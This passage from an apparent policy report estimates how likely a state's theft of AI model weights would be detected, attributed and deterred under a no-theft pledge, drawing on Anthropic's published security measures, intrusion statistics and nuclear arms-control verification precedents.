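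Investigators also need access to the suspect model. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) divides fingerprints into white-box methods, which require the model's internal data, and black-box methods, which require only sending it questions. A state accused of theft is unlikely to hand over the weights, so a foreign developer would often have to rely on black-box methods. It would then have to rule out distillation, which can make two models respond in similar ways even if no weights were stolen.

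Neither a watermark nor a fingerprint will reveal the theft if an intelligence service runs the stolen model on its own computers and lets nobody else use it, because outsiders will have no model to query or inspect. These methods are more useful against a state that passes the weights to its companies. Any company that offered the model to the public would risk exposing the theft, so it might have to keep the model for internal use or give up some of the commercial benefit. If a company did release the model, proof would come only after the release, perhaps many months after the thief finished copying the weights.

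### What Anthropic has published about its monitoring

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had added more than 100 security controls. Some, such as software that lets only approved programs run on employees' computers, are meant to prevent theft of its model weights. To detect theft, Anthropic collects security logs in one place, analyses them automatically, sends alerts about suspicious activity, monitors access to the weights and plants decoys. About 5% of its employees worked on security or related tasks at the time.

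To set the outbound limits, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, and it credits this work with improving its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. But it wrote only that it expected "over time" to reach limits that would make it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed. It did not publish the limits then in force or the size of its models, so outsiders can't calculate how long a transfer would have taken.

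The protections also had a narrower purpose than a no-theft pledge. Anthropic designed them against criminals, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and states that attack many targets indiscriminately. It left out states that target Anthropic specifically, and employees working for a state who can get access to the weights, because it reasoned that the model would not make such states much more dangerous. Those priorities may be sensible when the worry is terrorists with biological weapons, but they leave out the most likely violator of a pledge, a state that specifically targets a leading developer. Any theft would violate the pledge, even if the model added little to what the thief could already do.

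Outside auditors reviewed an early design of the defences and suggested important improvements, and outside testers simulated attacks. The report doesn't give the number of simulated thefts, how many of them Anthropic's staff noticed or how quickly, so it includes no measured detection rate, either Anthropic's own or an outsider's. Anthropic's several security certificates don't provide one either, because they mainly confirm that a company has suitable procedures and follows them.

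A developer that staged thefts of dummy weights could publish the results without revealing much about its defences. It would need to state only the number of attempts, how many the staff noticed, and what fraction of the file had left before they noticed.

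## How likely detection would be under a no-theft pledge

No developer has published how often its staff would notice a theft of weights, so any estimate of the detection probability, *p*, has to rely on tests, ordinary intrusions and espionage cases. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to decide which of these cases a theft of weights would resemble.

### Victims and outsiders combined

Let *v* be the chance that the victim would notice a violation without help within a year of the thief's first access. Let *o* be the chance that an outsider notices within that year when the victim doesn't. Then

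*p* = *v* + (1 − *v*)*o*

If *v* is 30% and *o* is 20%, victims notice 30 of every 100 thefts and outsiders find 14 of the other 70, so *p* is 44%.

The ceiling argument is right only if *o* is zero. Outsiders raise *p* most when victims are bad at noticing theft. An *o* of 50% adds 45 percentage points to *p* if *v* is 10%, but only 5 if *v* is 90%.

When both are measured over the same period, *v* is at least as high as the self-detection rate, *s*(1 − *u*), because the self-detection rate leaves out thefts that an outsider reported first.

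### From noticing a theft to proving it

Before it complains, a government also needs to trace the theft to a state and have usable evidence. Evidence is usable if it shows that the thief took something the pledge covers and the government is willing to reveal it. The table multiplies *p* by the chance that investigators can trace a noticed theft to a state, and by the chance that the government has usable evidence if they do. All the inputs are assumptions.

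| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim notices within a year (*v*) | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Outsider notices what the victim misses (*o*) | 1% | 12% | 50% |
| Someone notices (*p*) | 5% | 26% | 90% |
| Investigators trace the theft to a state | 16% | 67% | 90% |
| The government has usable evidence | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| Noticed, traced and proved | 0.3% | 13% | 73% |

The low scenario relies on the least encouraging records. Military organisations noticed 4% of the successful attacks in the Pentagon's 1990s tests. The chance that outsiders detect the theft is set at only 1% because the thief enters a single company with tools nobody has seen before. Sophos could name the group responsible in 16% of its pure data theft cases, and Mandiant found evidence of theft in 40% of its 2025 investigations. This scenario is probably too pessimistic, because a modern developer should detect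 more attacks than a military base did in 1995.

The middle scenario starts from the espionage cases in Mandiant's data and assumes that 30% of state thefts ever come to light. If the time to discovery follows the pattern of those cases, 87% of these thefts come to light within a year, which makes *p* about 26%. Victims made about 60% of the discoveries in Mandiant's cases and outsiders about 40%, not counting cases that the attackers announced themselves. Dividing the 26% in the same way gives the values of *v* and *o* in the table. The 30% is a guess. If it were 10%, *p* would be 9%, and if it were 60%, *p* would be 52%. The figures for attribution and evidence are also guesses, and generous ones compared with the records behind the low scenario. They assume that intelligence agencies would help with a stolen AI model, which they would not do for the small firms in Sophos' data.

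The high scenario assumes that defences designed to protect weights work as their designers hope. A developer would reach a *v* of 80% if limits on outbound data stretched the transfer to 160 days and its staff had a 1% chance of catching the thief each day. An *o* of 50% would probably require an intelligence agency with good access to the thief's communications. The other two figures assume complete logs, a watermark in the weights and a government willing to publish what it knows.

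The results in the last row differ by a factor of more than 200, largely because the weaknesses at each step multiply.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the decision about whether another state has complied as essentially political, because some uncertainty nearly always remains after the technical analysis. Leaders then have to decide whether an ambiguous act matters enough to pursue. The table doesn't include the chance that they say nothing.

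### How soon a discovery would come

The simplest model of detection gives an intruder the same chance of discovery every day. Times to discovery then follow an exponential curve. With a median of 122 days, the share of eventual discoveries that defenders have made by day *t* is

1 − 2^(−*t*/122)

The table compares this with a slower curve based on the BRICKSTORM intrusions, which lasted 393 days on average.

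| Days since the thief got in | Found by then, median of 122 days | Found by then, average of 393 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11% | 5% |
| 30 | 16% | 7% |
| 90 | 40% | 20% |
| 180 | 64% | 37% |
| 365 | 87% | 60% |

These percentages cover only thefts that are eventually discovered. In the hypothetical case, the thief finished copying the weights 21 days after getting in. On the faster curve, defenders would catch 11% of the eventually discovered thieves by then. If only 30% of thefts were ever discovered, that would be about 3% of all thieves. The size of the transfer might raise that figure by making the theft easier to notice.

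Real dwell times are also more spread out than an exponential curve. With the overall median of 14 days from Mandiant's 2025 data, the curve would put 29% of discoveries in the first week and almost none after six months. The actual shares were 41.5% and 11.6%. If espionage cases are spread out similarly, defenders catch more spies in the first few weeks than the table suggests, but more spies also go undetected for over a year.

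### What a year of silence would mean

Verification should also reassure the parties. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) describes the purpose of verification as raising confidence that the parties are complying and leaving time to respond if they aren't. How much confidence a year without a detected theft should give depends on *p*, the probability of detection.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that the other side has stolen a model once. It waits a year for the theft to come to light, and nothing does. Assuming no false alarms, the chance that there was a theft is now

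0.3(1 − *p*) / (0.3(1 − *p*) + 0.7)

With the middle scenario's *p* of 26%, the government's estimate is 24%, so the year of silence has barely changed it. With a *p* of 90%, the estimate falls to 4%. In the low scenario, it is still 29%.

Several years without a detected theft are better evidence against a policy of regular theft than against a single theft at a tempting moment. If the government starts with a 30% suspicion that the other state steals a model every year, five years without a detection reduce this to about 9%, even with a *p* of 26%, because the state would have had to escape notice five times. But if the other state decides afresh each year whether to steal, with a 30% chance each time, the same record leaves a 24% chance of a theft in each of the five years and a 75% chance that at least one took place.

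### How large the penalty would have to be

A state that considers only its own advantage will steal if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Let *G* be the value of the stolen model to the thief, *F* the penalty and *d* the chance that the other side detects and proves the theft. If the thief keeps the model either way, the penalty deters only when

*F* > *G* / *d*

In the middle scenario *d* is 13%, so the penalty must be more than about 7.7 times the gain. A model worth $2 billion to the thief would require a penalty of more than $15 billion. In the high scenario the multiple is 1.4, and in the low one it is over 300, which no plausible sanction could reach.

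If detection also interrupted the theft, so that every detected thief lost the benefit, the required multiple would fall from 7.7 to 5.7 in the middle scenario. It would fall from 1.4 to about 0.14 in the high scenario, so even a small penalty would be enough.

The penalty also has to be believable. According to the Congressional Research Service, many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to lack the military means or political will to respond to Soviet violations, however well it detected them. In *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, Ifft (2014) calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If a government punished only half of the thefts it could prove, the 7.7 in the middle scenario would double to about 15.

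Deterrence depends on the thief's own estimate of these chances. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) points out that a government trying to persuade a violator that cheating leaves it worse off won't know how likely the violator thought detection was. A state confident in its hackers might put *d* at 5% when it is really 13%, and would then have to expect a penalty 20 times the gain to be deterred. If a developer keeps its excellent defences secret, they may catch such a thief but fail to deter the attempt.

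### Repeated thefts

A state that steals more than once runs a greater risk. If every theft has the same independent chance *p* of detection, the chance that someone notices at least one of *n* thefts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

However, the thief may need only one success. The chance that at least one theft goes unnoticed, 1 − *p*ⁿ, also rises with every attempt.

| Number of thefts | At least one noticed, *p* = 26% | At least one missed, *p* = 26% | At least one noticed, *p* = 90% | At least one missed, *p* = 90% |
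|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| 3 | 59% | 98% | 99.9% | 27% |
| 5 | 78% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 41% |

The first and third columns of percentages matter to a government checking whether the pledge is holding. Even in the middle scenario, it would probably know of a violation after five thefts. The other two columns matter to the developer, which loses the full value of a model the first time a theft succeeds. Even with a *p* of 90%, a thief who made five attempts would have a 41% chance of at least one unnoticed theft.

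AI models become outdated, though, so a state that wanted to keep up with a leading developer would have to steal every new generation, and each theft would be another chance of being detected. Investigators who find one theft may also recognise the same tools in the records of earlier ones. A state that steals once and has its own researchers build on the stolen model avoids both problems.

### The standard in nuclear arms control

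In the 1970s, American officials considered a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to offset the danger. The Reagan administration thought this standard too weak and replaced it with one called "effective verification". Its officials also wanted to detect violations that posed no military risk, because the United States might suffer politically if the Soviet Union seemed able to break treaties at will.

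The Congressional Research Service found that the two standards were quite similar in practice. In 1988 Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, testified in favour of the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. He claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily meaningful force of banned missiles for any length of time without the United States getting some sign of it. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, similarly concluded from almost 40 years of arms control that the only workable standard was to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately.

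Nitze could be confident partly because a secret missile force must be large to matter and must stay in existence, so satellites and inspectors have a new chance to find it every week. But a single copy of a leading model's weights could matter by itself, and the thief in the invented case needed only three weeks to make one.

Responding in time would also be harder. *Verification and the New START Treaty* (DeSutter, 2010), written by a former head of the State Department's work on verification, judges effectiveness partly by how difficult it is to deny violators the benefits of cheating. A similar test in the Foreign Service Journal is whether timely remedies could reverse the damage. A government that discovers a hidden missile can demand its destruction and watch the other side cut it up, but it can't confirm that a thief has erased every copy of a stolen model. It could try to cut the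 thief off from the chips needed to run the model on a large scale, or the developer could release a better model to make the stolen one less valuable, but either would probably take months.

### Detection goals for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines detection probability as the chance that, if a state has diverted a given amount of material, the agency's work will detect it. When inspectors plan how many items to measure, they use 90% as a "high" level and 20% as a "low" one. The 2022 edition describes how planners can set a required detection probability for each state and a time limit for detecting a diversion.

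The agency bases its deadlines on how long a state would need to turn the material into parts for a bomb:

| Material | Time to make bomb components | Deadline for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as pure compounds | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

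The deadlines are for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities. It allows longer ones elsewhere.

By this reasoning, stolen weights belong in the first row, because a thief with suitable computers can run them almost as soon as the copy is complete. The agency counts from the diversion, so in the invented case the deadline would fall a month after the copying ended, on day 51 after the thief got in. With a median discovery time of 122 days, defenders would have made about 25% of their eventual discoveries by then. If 30% of thefts are ever discovered, the chance of meeting the deadline is under 8%, well below even the agency's low level. The middle scenario's 26% is higher only because it allows a whole year.

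A pledge compares less favorably with nuclear inspections than it might seem, because the IAEA also usually sets its statistical tests to raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. False alarms would matter under a pledge too, since a false accusation of theft could do lasting damage to relations between two nuclear powers.

### Why inspectors of declared material have an advantage

A state under IAEA inspection declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check the stock against the declaration. They also seal containers and install cameras so they can tell later whether someone has opened or moved one.

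The declaration lets inspectors choose their probability of detecting a diversion by deciding how many containers to open. Suppose a state declares 100 full containers but has secretly emptied ten. If inspectors open two at random and always recognise an empty one, they have a 19% chance of finding the diversion. If they open 20, the chance is 90%.

A developer can't detect the theft of a model by checking whether anything is missing, because copying leaves the original in place. The evidence is in logs that may be incomplete or in a data centre that the thief controls.

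Ifft, who took part in several American arms control negotiations, explains the value of an agreed baseline in similar terms. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors arrived at a base already knowing how many missiles, bombers and warheads the host claimed to have there. The two sides had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications by early 2014. Every missile and heavy bomber also carried a unique identifier, so an inspector who found a missile without a matching entry would have had evidence of a violation.

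Undeclared activities are much harder to find, and inspectors too have had to rely on outsiders and accidents to find them. A dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and a leak that killed people living nearby exposed the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production. UN and IAEA inspectors discovered most of Iraq's violations only after the first Gulf War gave them access to its sites. A theft of weights is more like these cases than like a missing barrel of uranium. These cases show that *o* can be well above zero, but also that discovery may come long after the violation began.

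### Sharing news of incidents

In the middle scenario, doubling *v* from 16% to 32% would raise *p* from 26% to 40%. Doubling *o* from 12% to 24% would raise *p* to 36%. Doubling both would raise it to 48%, so more than half of thefts would still go unnoticed for at least a year. Detection would have to improve by more than this to bring *p* near the IAEA's high level.

Developers could tell each other promptly about intrusions and the tools involved. This works best against a state that steals from several of them. If it enters five developers and each has an independent 16% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is

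1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%

If the first developer to notice could show the others exactly what to search for, the chance of detecting each of the five thefts could rise from 16% to as much as 58%. Anthropic found its models' intrusions this way, by searching its old records after hearing about OpenAI's trouble.

Sharing details of intrusions does not help detect a thief who breaks into only one company. It also requires victims to admit to competitors that they were breached. They might be more willing to report breaches to a neutral office that passed on the technical details without naming the victims, as security firms already do for their clients.

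### Warnings from governments

An intelligence agency that sees signs of a theft could warn the developer. The rise in outside notifications Mandiant saw in 2019 suggests that such warnings can raise *o*. Governments could also keep a small team in permanent contact with the security staff at each of a handful of AI developers. Some of those staff would need clearance to read secret intelligence.

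To protect its source, the agency could give the developer a general reason to investigate, such as a list of suspicious addresses of which only one matters. Such a warning may let the developer stop the transfer, but it does little to support a complaint.

A warning from an agency would be most useful before the copying is over. In the invented case, the developer would have had eight days to act before the transfer began if an agency had warned it on 10 March, when the intruder reached the servers with the weights. A warning in April would have helped only with attribution.

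### Independent monitors

Arms control inspectors have long monitored exits. Ifft reports that American inspectors at a Russian missile plant in Votkinsk carried out more than 100,000 inspections of road vehicles and 11,000 of railway wagons over 21 years. Just as a missile can leave a factory only through a few gates, a developer's weights should leave its data centre only through a few network connections. A monitor could record the traffic there and keep the records where an intruder can't delete them.

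The inspectors in Votkinsk watched the country that might cheat, but a similar monitor under a no-theft pledge would have to watch the potential victim. An American developer would be very unlikely to let Chinese officials observe its servers, so the monitor would have to come from the US government, a private auditing firm or a neutral country. Such a monitor could notice thefts that the developer's staff miss, and would report them even if the company preferred to keep quiet. But China could dismiss an American monitor's evidence as biased, and the monitor's copy of the records would become another target for spies.

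Monitoring would have to be continuous. The Foreign Service Journal describes an on-site inspection as essentially a snapshot of one time and place, so an annual inspection would probably miss a transfer that takes a week.

Monitors could also look for the stolen model where the thief uses it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines ways for states to check how others use AI chips. One is a network tap, a device vetted by both sides that intercepts data passing between chips to see whether it fits the declared work. The paper notes that checking compliance with most rules on AI models mainly means identifying which models, data and code somebody used, so that a verifier can test them. One such test could compare a model with the fingerprint of a stolen one.

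A state would then have to keep the stolen weights out of its declared data centres. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses and confirming that there are no undeclared ones, and the second is again harder. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think tracking chips from the factory is more promising than looking for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow.

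This would suit an agreement to limit the training of very powerful models better than it would suit a no-theft pledge. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips running for several months, but an intelligence service that ran one stolen model for its own analysts might need far fewer and could stay below any threshold. Much of the technology does not exist yet, and both governments would have to allow inspections far more intrusive than the pledge itself. Careless inspections could even expose a developer's models to theft, which is why Baker and colleagues stress confidentiality so heavily.

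### People who might talk

Both studies also consider programmes that encourage insiders to report violations. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for many kinds of agreement. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

The chance that an insider reveals a theft depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of telling the other side within a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 18% for 20 people and more than 99% for 500. An intelligence service could probably steal and keep a set of weights with a team of about 20, and it would choose people unlikely to talk. A company that built products on the stolen model would have to involve many more people or lie to them about its origin.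 Commercial use of a stolen model is therefore easier to detect through insiders than secret government use, as it is with fingerprints.

### Planned attacks

Regular staged thefts could raise *v* as well as measure it, since staff can learn from each one they miss. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of staged thefts, the level the IAEA calls high, a developer would need to catch 29 in a row. At one test a month, that would take almost two and a half years.

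Governments could make the tests more demanding by lending developers the staff who attack foreign networks. Testing several developers together would give results sooner, but the average could hide one weak company.

Publishing good results might deter thieves by raising their estimate of *d*. Publishing bad results would invite an attack, so developers would want to fix the weaknesses first. Until then, an auditor could hold the results and confirm only that the tests took place.

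### What a pledge can do with weak verification

States have made agreements without much verification before. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, had no verification provisions of its own. The US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, told senators that it needed no detailed measures because neither side had an interest in evading it. Both sides already planned to make the reductions, and for most of the treaty's first decade they could still rely on inspections under an older treaty. A no-theft pledge would have no such inspections to rely on, and at least one side would probably gain from stealing.

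A better argument is that the victim's government could cite the pledge when accusing another state of theft. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, one witness argued that Russian violations of the INF Treaty were easier to expose, counter and reverse within the treaty than without it. The same could be true of model theft. Under a pledge, the thief's government would have to deny the theft or explain why the promise didn't apply, rather than describe espionage as something all states do. Other countries may also be more willing to join sanctions against a state that has broken its word.

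Partial deterrence is also worth having. In the middle scenario, a penalty of three times the gain would not prevent every theft, but a state might still give up thefts that offer little or that its hackers expect to have trouble hiding. Leaders who have made a public promise may also restrain officials and contractors who steal on their own initiative. Observed Chinese hacking of American companies declined around the time of the 2015 pledge, although the decline had begun earlier.

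DeSutter warns, by contrast, that an agreement can leave governments worse off if they overestimate how well they can verify it, because they feel falsely secure and pursue other protections with less urgency. Suppose a state attempts ten thefts a year without a pledge and four succeed. Under a pledge, it attempts only five, but developers trust the promise and cut back on security, so the success rate doubles from 40% to 80%. The state still obtains four models a year, and the developers are less likely to notice because they have fewer people on watch.
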